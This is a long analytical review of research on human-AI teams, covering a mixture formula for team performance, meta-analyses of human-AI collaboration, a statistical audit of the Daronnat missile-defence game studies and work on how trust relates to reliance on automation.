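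The formula holds exactly only for scores that are simple averages over the items the partners divide, such as accuracy or recall. If the officer and the agent each take a random half of the suitcases, together they flag 13 on average, 7.5 of them correctly. Their precision is 0.58, not the 0.625 the formula gives, because the less precise agent does more of the flagging.

The solo scores that Daronnat and colleagues collected for players and agents allow a first check of the formula.

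### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people cede control without regard to who would do better at that moment. Players might instead leave the easy missiles to the agent and take over when it is about to miss. To allow for this, let c, h and a vary from one kind of case to another. The average score is then

P = c̄·h̄ + (1 − c̄)·ā + Cov(c, h − a)

where the bars denote averages. The last term is a covariance, which is positive when people keep more control in the cases where they have the greater advantage over the agent.

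This term can be large. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) constructed an example in which doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Alone, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and an algorithm is off by 0.5. Patients come in two equally common kinds, and the doctor's own judgement always has an average weight of 0.5, so the simple formula predicts an error of 0.625 grades.

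| How the doctor weighs the two judgements | Team's average error |
|---|---|
| Relies mostly on whichever is worse for that kind of patient | 0.79 |
| Relies mostly on whichever is better | 0.53 |
| Relies mostly on whichever is better, and the two differ more in where they do well | 0.45 |

The team can do worse than both partners or better than both, even with the same solo averages and the same average control share. Donahue and colleagues also proved that a team in their model cannot beat its better partner if the weight is constant, or if one partner is at least as good as the other on every kind of case.

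Their model still assumes that the team's result for any kind of case lies between what the two partners would achieve alone. That assumption fails if people correct the agent's errors. An agent that always aims slightly too high may miss every missile on its own but quickly bring the crosshair close to each one. A player who only has to nudge the crosshair down could then hit missiles that neither would have hit alone.

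In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) tested a browser extension that lets a language model and a person take turns at tasks such as finding a forum post. The agent displays each planned step for up to five seconds and carries it out unless the person objects. With GPT-4o as the agent, the agent alone completed 48% of tasks, people alone 89%, and the two together 95%. People took only 15.2% of the steps, so the formula predicts 54%. This prediction is far too low because some steps matter more than others. People tended to step in when the agent was stuck or doing something obviously wrong, and one good step could rescue the whole task.

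A much weaker model, Llama 8B, succeeded on 4% of tasks alone and 81% with help. That is also far above the formula's 44%, but below what people scored without an agent. The test had only 27 tasks, and the users were three of the researchers, so the GPT-4o team's six-point advantage over people alone is a difference of fewer than two tasks. The gap between 54% and 95% is much harder to attribute to chance.

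The model also treats h and a as fixed, although ceding control may itself change how well the person performs. A player who has handed over most of the aiming may pay less attention and react slowly when they take over. If the player's hit rate falls from 50% to 30% when they keep only 20% of control, the score with the 70% agent is 62% instead of 66%. The player's hit rate could also rise, since having fewer missiles to handle leaves more time for each. In both cases the straight line becomes a curve, which researchers can trace reliably only by assigning people different control shares in an experiment.

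### Whether teams beat the better partner

According to the simple formula, a team can at best match its better partner. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis in which AI agents search for and select studies of people working with generative AI, then extract the results. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

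Teams did better than people alone by 0.53, a medium-sized gain, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because more than nine-tenths had no score for the AI alone. Without that score, an experiment can show that an agent helps people, but not whether the team does better than the agent alone.

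The shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments but remains significant. Part of it may be a statistical artefact, because even if two partners are equally good, chance will put one ahead in any given experiment, and comparing the team with the higher scorer makes the team look slightly worse than it is. The gain over people alone may also be overestimated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, a common sign of publication bias. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, though a second AI model that checked the figures extracted from 30 papers found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

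The same researchers had found a similar pattern in mostly older kinds of AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, each with all three scores. On average, human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner by 0.23. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

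The simple formula cannot produce the gain of 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. The formula fits this result if people had about 22% of the control. In a bird-identification task with the same design, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81% and the two together 90%. The formula cannot fit this result, because it always gives a team score between the two individual scores. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

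*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examined this judgement in seven sets of medical data. Clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. Provided the team never changes an answer on which both partners agree, it can beat an AI that is more accurate than the clinician only if the clinician is right more often than wrong when overruling the AI.

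In one of the studies, radiologists assessing knee scans were right 76% of the time alone, the AI alone was right 80% of the time, and the team was right 77% of the time. The radiologists and the AI disagreed 507 times. In 440 of those cases the radiologists kept their own answer, which was right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so overruling the AI lost more correct answers than it gained.

The team beat both partners in only three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, yet by Campagner and colleagues' own counts, the clinicians kept their original answer in at least two-thirds of disagreements. Too little reliance on the AI seems a simpler explanation than the "dominance trap" the paper describes, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The clinicians may have been reluctant to change a diagnosis they had already committed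 to.

People might rely on agents more wisely if they could see whether they or the agent had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When the AI explained its output but participants got no such feedback, teams fell short of the better partner by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, teams beat the better partner by 0.30, although the interval for that estimate includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might explain the result. Players who see every hit and miss in a game get a chance to learn from feedback, which many of these studies did not give participants.

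There is less evidence on particular professions. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that compared these teams with the model alone, the teams did not consistently do better.

These averages also depend on which agents researchers tested. Since *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of the models in it are probably weaker than those people use now. As agents improve, a will exceed h on more tasks, and people will have to choose their interventions more carefully to improve the result.

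### How the choice of score changes the answer

Many tasks have no obvious single score. An experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how much can depend on the choice of score. Five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers thought aloud while doing a data-science exercise with a coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The exercise was to predict which employees would leave, but the data deliberately included no record of who had left. Without human intervention, the agent invents a label for who left using some of the columns, then predicts that label from the same columns. The model's measured accuracy is about 90%, but this figure is meaningless because the label was made from the inputs. Data scientists call this label leakage.

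The researchers graded each notebook on two scales, each with four items worth up to two points. Completeness covered whether the notebook recommended a method, ran from start to finish, showed example outputs and discussed practical use. Validity covered whether it dealt with the missing label, created a sensible substitute and avoided two kinds of leakage. A language model proposed the grades and two researchers checked them, changing 15 of 160. Two researchers also rated how much of the decision-making each participant had kept on a five-point scale. Participants answered questions about what they had built.

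People who delegated more completed more of the task but understood less of it. One designer submitted a complete notebook but could not answer any of the questions about how it worked.

Ma and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. The 13 participants who left the implementation to the agent averaged 52% for validity, compared with 62% for the six who steered it themselves, a gap of less than one point on the eight-point scale. They did test the difference in validity between participants with high and low understanding, and found it was not significant. Leakage was common regardless of who was in charge. It affected 11 of the 15 notebooks that contained a model, and none of those 11 participants noticed it.

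The validity scores may even be too high for people who kept control. Graders skipped any item that did not apply, so someone who never got as far as training a model could not lose points for leakage. Three notebooks were so incomplete that the researchers left them out of the validity analysis.

Trust was not significantly linked to either grade, but participants who trusted the agent more were more confident in the result, more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with using the agent (0.53). Two of the four items in the trust measure were about how comfortable people were delegating, so it partly measured willingness to hand over control.

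The study has no solo baselines, so it can't show whether any participant improved on what the agent would have produced unaided. The researchers chose a task that neither a person nor a model could do adequately alone in 30 minutes. The participants came from one company, rated their own trust and expertise, and chose how much to delegate. The time limit may also have favored delegating. The company had used the exercise in hiring and gave applicants several days to do it without AI. With that much time, the participants who kept control might also have finished, and delegating might have had no advantage even in completeness.

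## A worked case: the missile-defence game

In 2021, Daronnat and colleagues used the missile game to test how an agent's reliability and predictability affect trust, steering and the team's score. Their published figures are detailed enough to work out control shares, try out the mixture formula and check their claim that behaviour predicts trust.

### How the experiment ran

Thirty people, most of them postgraduate students, played in a quiet lab at the University of Strathclyde. After a short tutorial, each played a session alone and then a session with each of five agents, in an order designed to balance out practice effects. Every session had an easy, a medium and a hard round of 90 seconds each. These rounds had 22, 45 and 90 missiles respectively, according to Daronnat's thesis, and the missiles also fell faster in the harder rounds. After each round with an agent, players rated the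 statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11. After each session they filled in a workload questionnaire.

Each agent calculated where a missile would be by the time a shot could reach it, and aimed there. The researchers added a random error to that aim, with a wider spread for less reliable agents. Alpha and Beta also had a constant bias, whose direction differed between players but stayed the same throughout a session. Gamma and Delta had only the random error, and Epsilon had no error at all.

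One sentence in the method section reverses the reliabilities, listing Beta and Delta as hitting about 70% of missiles when working alone and Alpha and Gamma about 30%. The results tables in the same paper label Alpha and Gamma as the reliable pair, and a summary table in the thesis also lists 70% for them. The results would make little sense if Beta and Delta were the reliable pair, because players let Alpha and Gamma do most of the aiming and scored well with them.

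| | Hits alone | Errors | Team recall | Seconds of steering per round | Trust (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | – | 0.64 | 25.12 | – |
| Alpha | about 70% | predictable | 0.82 | 5.34 | 7.82 |
| Gamma | about 70% | unpredictable | 0.72 | 10.61 | 6.28 |
| Beta | about 30% | predictable | 0.60 | 24.18 | 2.16 |
| Delta | about 30% | unpredictable | 0.58 | 27.68 | 2.17 |
| Epsilon | 100% | none | 0.98 | 1.02 | 10.61 |

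Reliability had a large effect on all three measures. Players trusted the 70% agents far more than the 30% agents, steered much less with them and hit more missiles. Every player used every agent, so differences between players can't explain these effects.

### Control shares and the mixture formula

People playing alone moved the crosshair for only 25 of the 90 seconds, presumably because they spent the rest waiting for a missile or firing. Dividing steering time by the length of the round would therefore give them a control share of 28%, even though they had full control. It is better to divide by the time people spend steering when they play alone. With Alpha, they steered for 5.34 seconds, or 21% of the 25.12 seconds they steered alone.

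The same conversion gives c for the other agents in the mixture formula, P = a + c·(h − a). Here h is 0.64, the players' average recall when playing alone, and a is 0.7, 0.3 or 1, depending on the agent.

| | Control share | Recall predicted | Recall achieved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 21% | 0.69 | 0.82 | +0.13 |
| Gamma | 42% | 0.67 | 0.72 | +0.05 |
| Epsilon | 4% | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
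| Beta | 96% | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Delta | 110%, treated as 100% | 0.64 | 0.58 | −0.06 |

The formula is close for Epsilon and Beta but badly wrong for Alpha. Measuring control differently wouldn't fix this, because with these solo scores the formula can't give more than 0.70 at any control share. Practice alone can't explain the gap either. Everyone played alone first, so their solo recall was probably above 0.64 by the time they met the agents. But to reach 0.82 with Alpha while doing 21% of the steering, players would have needed a solo recall of 1.26, and the maximum is 1. For Gamma the required figure is only 0.75, so practice could account for the whole gap.

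Part of Alpha's surplus may come from the player's use of the trigger, which the agents' solo scores don't include. The number of shots per incoming missile, calculated as recall divided by precision, was roughly 1.1 for people playing alone (0.64 / 0.57) and 1.4 with either Alpha (0.82 / 0.60) or Gamma (0.72 / 0.53). Players who had less steering to do seem to have fired more often, which gave them second chances at missiles. The log of steering time does not record this contribution.

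Players fired at about the same rate with Alpha and Gamma, so the number of shots can't explain why Alpha's team beat Gamma's. Their shots hit more often with Alpha, perhaps because they corrected its bias with small nudges. They may also have corrected some of the bias without steering. Missiles fall, so a player who knows that the agent aims too low can wait a moment before firing.

The unreliable agents were slightly worse than no agent. With Delta, people steered for longer than they did alone and still hit slightly fewer missiles (recall was 0.06 lower). When a player alone lets go of the stick, the crosshair stays where it is, but with an agent, letting go hands over control, and a bad agent then moves the crosshair somewhere unhelpful. Steering time with Delta therefore includes time spent undoing the agent's work, so it isn't quite comparable to steering time without an agent.

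With Gamma, recall rose from 0.64 to 0.72, but precision fell from 0.57 to 0.53, and F1 stayed at 0.60. The agent therefore helped if the goal is to save cities, but made no difference if avoiding wasted shots matters equally.

### What predictability changed

The experiment's most interesting comparison is between Alpha and Gamma, which were supposed to be equally good alone and to differ only in the pattern of their errors. With Alpha, players' hit rate was 10 percentage points higher, they steered for half as long, and their trust ratings were 1.5 points higher. All three differences were significant and larger than 0.8 standard deviations. Because the same people used both agents in a balanced order, we can reasonably attribute these results to the difference between the agents.

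That difference may not have been purely one of predictability. Daronnat and colleagues ran simulations to check that the two agents were equally reliable, and found no significant difference between their scores. That isn't evidence that the agents were equal, particularly when the paper gives neither the scores nor the number of simulated games. If Alpha was a few points better alone, part of its advantage was ordinary reliability.

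Players also believed that Alpha was more reliable. In the thesis, Alpha averaged 4.13 for "The system is reliable" and Gamma 3.47, apparently on a seven-point scale. That is understandable, since players never saw the agents work alone, only the team's results, which were better with Alpha. Predictability may have raised trust directly, or it may have improved the score and led players to give the agent some of the credit. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

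With the unreliable agents, predictability made hardly any difference to trust or recall. Average trust was 2.16 for Beta, the biased agent, and 2.17 for Delta, the random one, both close to the bottom of the scale. Players found Beta slightly less demanding. They also steered about 3.5 seconds less with it, a difference that Daronnat and colleagues mark as significant in their table but not in their text. The researchers conclude that they had set the reliability of these agents too low for players to notice how the errors differed. The thesis supports this conclusion, because players asked whether the system was very unpredictable gave Beta 5.80 and Delta 5.53. The manipulation of predictability hadn't worked at that level of reliability, so the result is weak evidence on whether predictability matters for poor agents in general.

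None of this shows that trust changed how much people steered. Players gave each rating after the round, when they already knew how much they had needed to correct the agent.

### Auditing the claim that behaviour predicts trust

Daronnat and colleagues fitted linear regressions, which predict each trust rating from a weighted sum of other variables, and report an R² of 0.915 for the best one. R² normally means the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for, so this value would mean that software could work out a player's trust almost exactly. However, the model's eight variables included the workload questionnaire, age and gender as well as steering time, difficulty and three performance scores, so it didn't rely on behaviour alone.

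The R² values for single variables don't look right. With one variable, R² should be the square of its ordinary correlation with trust. The paper reports rank correlations, which compare the order of values instead of the values themselves, but the two are usually close. Steering time has a correlation of −0.80 with trust, so its R² should be around 0.64, but the published value is 0.082. Age has a correlation of 0.08, so its R² should be below 0.01, but the published value is 0.686. The published values would make a player's age a far better predictor of trust than whether the player kept pulling the crosshair away from the agent.

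A missing intercept would explain both figures. A regression line normally has the form

trust = b₀ + b₁·x

where the intercept, b₀, lets the line start at any height. Without it, the line has to pass through zero, and a player who never touched the stick would have a predicted trust of zero. In reality those were the players who trusted the agent most, so steering time looks useless. The thesis names the statistics libraries used for the analysis, and one of them is statsmodels, whose basic regression function leaves out the intercept unless the user adds it.

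Leaving it out also changes what statsmodels reports as R². The usual definition compares the model's errors with the spread of the ratings around their average:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared distance from the average rating)

Without an intercept, the comparison is with zero:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared rating)

The researchers say they aren't authorised to share the data, so what follows is a reconstruction from published averages and not a reanalysis. There were 90 ratings for each agent, from 30 players in three rounds. If the ± figures printed next to the averages are standard errors, the variance of the ratings is 90 times the standard error squared. The mean squared rating is the squared average plus that variance. For Alpha this gives

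7.82² + 90 × 0.26² = 61.15 + 6.08 = 67.24

to two decimals. Doing the same for the other agents and averaging all five gives 48.36. The average rating is 5.81, and its square is 33.73, so the mean squared distance from the average is 48.36 − 33.73 = 14.63.

Now take a model that knows nothing about the players and predicts 5.81 every time. Its usual R² is 0, as it should be. Its R² without an intercept is 33.73 / 48.36 = 0.70. Age does nearly as well as this constant because the players' ages were all fairly close to 27. For any single variable x, the formula without an intercept is

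R² = (mean of x × trust)² / (mean of x² × mean of trust²)

The mean of age times trust is the product of the two means plus the correlation times the two standard deviations, or 27 × 5.81 + 0.08 × 5.19 × 3.82 = 158.4. The mean of age squared is 27² + 5.19² = 755.9. The result is 158.4² / (755.9 × 48.36) = 0.686, the published value.

| | Correlation with trust | Published R² | Reconstructed without an intercept | Square of the correlation |
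|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.080 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.01 |
| Gender | −0.018 | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.00 |
| Difficulty | −0.079 | 0.575 | 0.573 | 0.01 |
| Recall | 0.614 | 0.793 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Steering time | −0.801 | 0.082 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The gender row assumes the researchers coded men as 1 and women as 2, and the difficulty row assumes codes of 1 to 3. The small mismatches for recall and steering time are about what one would expect from rank correlations and rounded averages.

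A second column in the published table fits the same explanation. It is labelled "Mean square error", but it seems to hold the part of the ratings' total sum of squares that each model accounts for, divided by the number of variables in the model. The 450 ratings have a mean square of 48.36, so their squares add up to about 21,760. For recall, which is a single variable, 0.793 × 21,760 is 17,256, and the published figure is 17,253. For the best model, which has eight variables, 0.915 × 21,760 / 8 is 2,489, and the published figure is 2,491.9. Neither published figure can be a mean square error, because a prediction that stays within the 1-to-11 scale can't be off by more than 10, or 100 when squared.

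The best model's mean squared error is (1 − 0.915) × 48.36 = 4.11, so its usual R² is 1 − 4.11 / 14.63 = 0.72. Refitting the model with an intercept might raise this a little. An R² of 0.72 is still high, but the predictions are typically off by about two points on the 11-point scale. Someone who looked only at the agent's name and ignored the player's behaviour would have done just as well, because the differences between the five agents' average ratings account for about 74% of the variation.

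The missing intercept probably misled the researchers about age and gender too. Adding them raised the published R² from 0.894 to 0.915, which Daronnat and colleagues take as support for a theory that people bring some of their trust with them. Neither variable correlates noticeably with trust, but both are always positive and vary fairly little compared with their averages, so together they can stand in for the missing constant. *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report of the same experiment, gave a best R² of 0.893 without age, gender or workload. It also printed the correlation between steering time and trust as +0.801, without the minus sign, which makes it appear that the players who steered most trusted the agent most.

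The analysis also treats repeated ratings from the same player as independent, which affects the p-values. For age, the published correlation is 0.08 with a p-value near 0.09. That p-value requires about 450 independent observations, which is the number of rated rounds (30 players × 5 agents × 3 rounds). But there were only 30 players, and counting each player's age 15 times adds no information about how age relates to trust. With 30 observations, the p-value would be about 0.67. Repeated ratings from one person also tend to be similar, so the analysis makes all the estimates look more precise than they are, although a correlation as strong as −0.80 would still be hard to attribute to chance.

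Daronnat and colleagues say that the trust ratings had a very low standard deviation, and conclude that the agents affected players consistently. The ± figures are small, at 0.26 for Alpha, but the reconstruction above only works if they are standard errors. The standard deviation for Alpha would then be about 2.5 points, so some players trusted it much more than others did.

The results still support a narrower claim, that in this game, with agents ranging from hopeless to perfect, people steered less with the agents they trusted more. Whether steering would also reveal trust in a single agent depends on how much of the −0.80 comes from differences between agents. An agent meeting a new person would also need a model that works on players it wasn't fitted to, and the researchers did not report testing any model this way.

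### Agents that fail in different ways

A companion experiment kept the agents' reliability similar and varied how they failed. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2020), in *Impact of agents' errors on performance, reliance and trust in human-agent collaboration*, had 24 people play with a baseline agent and three faulty versions of it. According to the thesis, each fault lasted 30 seconds and occurred in two of the session's four one-minute rounds. In a *lapse* the agent stopped moving. In a *slip* it kept aiming but missed nearly everything. In a *mistake* it went back and forth between missiles without reaching any of them.

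| | Recall | F1 | Seconds of steering | Control share | Trust (apparently out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.79 | 0.69 | 24.88 | 100% | – |
| No fault | 0.89 | 0.71 | 10.40 | 42% | 64 |
| Lapses | 0.87 | 0.73 | 13.15 | 53% | 44 |
| Slips | 0.86 | 0.71 | 13.44 | 54% | 47 |
| Mistakes | 0.85 | 0.70 | 15.25 | 61% | 45 |

Each fault lowered trust in the agent by 17 to 20 points but hardly affected the number of missiles hit, presumably because players took over when something went wrong. The three faulty agents got similar trust ratings, yet players steered about two seconds longer with the one that made mistakes than with the one that had lapses. Here the need to correct the agent seems to have affected steering more than trust did.

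Lapses did the least damage to performance. An agent that stops is easy to notice, and it doesn't drag the crosshair away while the player is trying to aim. Three coders who read the players' comments agreed reasonably well on which described lapses or mistakes, but much less well on slips. The evidence that lapses are less harmful is weak. The differences in F1 were only 0.02 or 0.03, with p-values of 0.044 and 0.048, and none of the differences in recall between pairs of agents was significant.

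Which fault harmed reliance most depends on how reliance is measured. Daronnat and colleagues conclude that slips were worse than mistakes. The results in the thesis support this if reliance is measured by the number of corrections, which was highest for slips. But players spent longer steering when the agent made mistakes (15.25 seconds) than when it made slips (13.44 seconds). They apparently made many brief adjustments to an agent with poor aim and took over for longer from one that couldn't choose a target.

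The baseline agent again did better in a team than the mixture formula allows. It hit about 80% of missiles alone according to the thesis chapter on this experiment, and players hit 79%, so the formula predicts about 80% whatever the control share. The team hit 89%. (The thesis's summary table lists the agent at 70%, which would make the surplus larger.)

The correlation between steering time and trust was only −0.25 here, compared with −0.80 in the first experiment. The agents were much more alike, so differences in reliability did less to push trust and steering in opposite directions. A designer therefore can't assume that steering time will generally reveal trust as well as it did in the first experiment.

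### Hiding the screen and explaining the agent

When the COVID-19 pandemic closed the lab, Daronnat moved the game online and ran two more studies. In the first, 96 people played with one agent of fixed reliability, and part of their view was blocked for half of each round. Moving clouds covered the top and bottom quarters of the screen, the whole top or bottom half was hidden, or everything went dark except a small area around the crosshair.

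| | Recall | Seconds of steering | Control share | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, clear view | 0.75 | 34.47 | 100% | – |
| Agent, clear view | 0.77 | 24.01 | 70% | 3.49 |
| Clouds | 0.74 | 23.71 | 69% | 3.83 |
| Darkness | 0.72 | 22.51 | 65% | 4.11 |
| Top half hidden | 0.79 | 25.13 | 73% | 3.90 |
| Bottom half hidden | 0.72 | 22.34 | 65% | 3.64 |

Trust was higher in every condition with a blocked view than in the one with a clear view, although the agent hadn't changed. Daronnat interprets the high trust in darkness as complacency, with people going along with the agent when they could see only what it showed them. That may be right, but the clear-view session came first, so some of the rise in trust could come from people getting used to the agent.

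Comparisons among the four blocked views are safer, because Daronnat varied their order. Trust was significantly higher in darkness than with the bottom half hidden, by about half a point, but steering time and recall were practically the same. Players steered significantly longer with the top half hidden than with the bottom half hidden, by nearly three seconds, but their trust didn't differ significantly. Trust and steering time therefore didn't clearly change together in either comparison. Across the whole study, trust had a correlation of −0.31 with steering time and almost none with recall (−0.08).

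Hiding the top half, where the missiles first appear, also gave the best recall of any condition. Daronnat had expected blocked views to hurt, and suggests that this one kept players alert. It could also have stopped them from shooting too early at distant missiles, but the published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In the last study, Daronnat tested whether showing players more about the task or the agent's reasoning would help. He divided 180 people among six displays, and each person played unaided, with the aiming agent, with the display, and with both. About 30% of the missiles were now harmless, and the agent erred by chasing harmless missiles or ignoring dangerous ones. One display marked which missiles were threats, another numbered them by priority, and others drew the missiles' paths, showed the agent's planned route or graphed the team's performance.

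People clearly destroyed more of the dangerous missiles with the aiming agent, but adding a display made no clear further difference. Alone, they destroyed between 65% and 71%, depending on the group, compared with between 85% and 87% with the agent. With both the agent and a display, they destroyed between 84% and 88%. For people without the aiming agent, the display of its planned route cut the share of dangerous missiles destroyed by 9 percentage points.

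Players trusted the agent about half a point less on the seven-point scale when a display showed which missiles it took for threats, whereas numbering the missiles barely changed trust (−0.07). Trust may have fallen because the threat display revealed the agent's misjudgements. If so, the drop isn't necessarily a failure, because people who can see an agent's errors can better judge how far to trust it.

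The evidence that displays changed reliance is weaker. Players with the threat markers steered for 23.8 seconds and those who saw the agent's planned route for 16.7, a significant difference. But these were different people, and most of the gap was probably there before anyone saw a display. In sessions with the agent and no display, which the thesis reports as averages over pairs of groups, the pair that included the threat-marker group steered for 22.4 seconds and the pair that included the planned-route group for 17.0. The trust comparison avoids this problem because Daronnat subtracted each person's rating of the agent without the display. Doing the same for steering time would have been a fairer test.

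## Testing whether people who trust an agent more give it more control

In the missile game, trust ratings had a correlation of −0.80 with the time people spent steering, which suggests that people give far more control to agents they trust. Research on other kinds of automation seems to contradict this. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that compared people with one another and found that those who trusted automation more relied on it only slightly more. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the two correlations compare different things.

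### A review of 25 correlations

Patton's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), contains an earlier version of the review and its data. Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the HFES annual conference for peer-reviewed studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance, which Patton calls dependence, through behaviour such as switching the automation on or agreeing with it. Patton excluded many papers because they did not report enough statistics.

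The 25 correlations between trust and reliance, drawn from ten papers, averaged 0.15 and ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance (0.15 squared). If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.15 means that in a random pair of people, the more trusting one also relies more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

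The average is less reliable than it looks. Weighting Patton's figures by sample size gives 0.165, but a single paper by Chien and colleagues accounts for half the weight, and without it the average falls to 0.10. The 0.71 comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six participants. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from −0.24 to 0.97, and another of their experiments, also with six people, gave −0.16. Unreported results may also have raised the average, as Patton notes that Wiczorek and Meyer gave the value of a significant correlation but not of a nonsignificant one.

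The average also combines different behaviours. People can rely on a warning system by acting on its alarms or by assuming there is no hazard when it is silent. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss hazards or to give false alarms. Both faults lowered trust by similar amounts. But people acted on alarms more when the aid tended to miss hazards, and relied on its silence more when it tended to give false alarms, so a single trust rating could not have predicted both behaviours.

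Correlations across people can be higher than 0.15. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people trusted the AI and how much they followed its recommendations. That accounts for 18% of the variation, compared with 2% for a correlation of 0.15, but still leaves most of it unexplained.

People can also follow an assistant they rate poorly. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated the reliability of one unhelpful assistant at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. These are averages, so they don't imply a low correlation between people's ratings and how often they followed the advice. Participants who gave the assistant a 4 might still have followed it more often than those who gave it a 1.

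Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments in which researchers changed the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance, though the ratio depends on how one converts ratings and behaviour to a common scale. In the missile game, trust ratings were higher for the 70% agents than for the 30% agents by 49% of the scale's range, while people's share of control was about 71 percentage points lower. By this measure, reliance changed more than trust. In both cases, people trusted a more reliable agent more and gave it more control. This is compatible with a weak correlation between trust and control among people who use the same agent.

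Patton found a somewhat stronger average correlation (−0.31) between trust and eye movements, with people who trusted the automation more looking at it less. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence for this is limited, because the average covers only three correlations, two from a study of 35 people and one from a study of six.

### Seventeen Army aviators

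The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory measured trust and several kinds of reliance in the same people. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications all at once. Automation was available for all four subtasks, and was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

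Aviators could switch on the automation at any time, which the researchers logged as delegation. A prompt also suggested using it when performance on a subtask fell below a threshold, and switching it on after a prompt counted as compliance. Reliance was the total time the automation was on. The aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation before the trials and filled in the Jian checklist after each trial.

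Neither measure of trust predicted any of the three behaviours. The p-values were nowhere near the usual threshold of 0.05:

| | General tendency to trust automation | Trust after each trial |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Compliance | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Reliance | above 0.48 | above 0.48 |

Delegation depended much more on the subtask. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of the 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to comply with a prompt when they reported a higher workload. The automation's reliability did not significantly affect how much they used it.

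Ranes and colleagues describe these results as a gap between belief and behaviour. The results show that trust was not a strong predictor, but a study of this size could easily miss a weak one. With 17 people, a correlation across people has to reach about 0.48 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.15, as in Patton's review, a study this small would detect it about 9% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 350 people. Four trials per aviator help detect changes within a person but add little information about differences between people.

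Trust scores varied between aviators, with a standard deviation of about 10 points on a checklist scored from 12 to 84, so a lack of variation in trust can't explain the result. The checklist may have been too general, since each rating covered the automation for all four subtasks. The aviators also gave each rating after the trial, so it could not have influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

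The finding on reliability is also hard to interpret. Ranes and colleagues suggest that aviators considered both 70% and 90% reliability good enough. The aviators may also have not noticed the difference in five busy minutes. Trust ratings would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers do not report whether the ratings differed between the two levels.

### Did using the automation improve the score?

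Each additional 10 percentage points of time with the automation on was associated with a score 1.06 points higher. Ranes and colleagues say that reliance "significantly improved" performance, but the study doesn't establish that reliance caused the higher scores, because the aviators chose how much to use the automation.

Those choices could have made the automation look more helpful than it was. Aviators automated tracking more often than communications. If tracking also tends to produce higher scores, automation time and score would rise together across subtasks even if the automation contributed nothing. The researchers say they allowed for differences between aviators in this analysis, but do not mention allowing for differences between subtasks. Practice could have a similar effect if aviators scored higher and used the automation more in later trials.

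The prompts also make it harder to tell how much the automation helped. They appeared when an aviator was doing badly, so low scores led to more automation. By itself, this would make the automation look less helpful than it was. But performance also tends to recover after an unusually bad spell, with or without help, which would make the automation look more helpful than it was. The published results aren't enough to tell which bias was larger.

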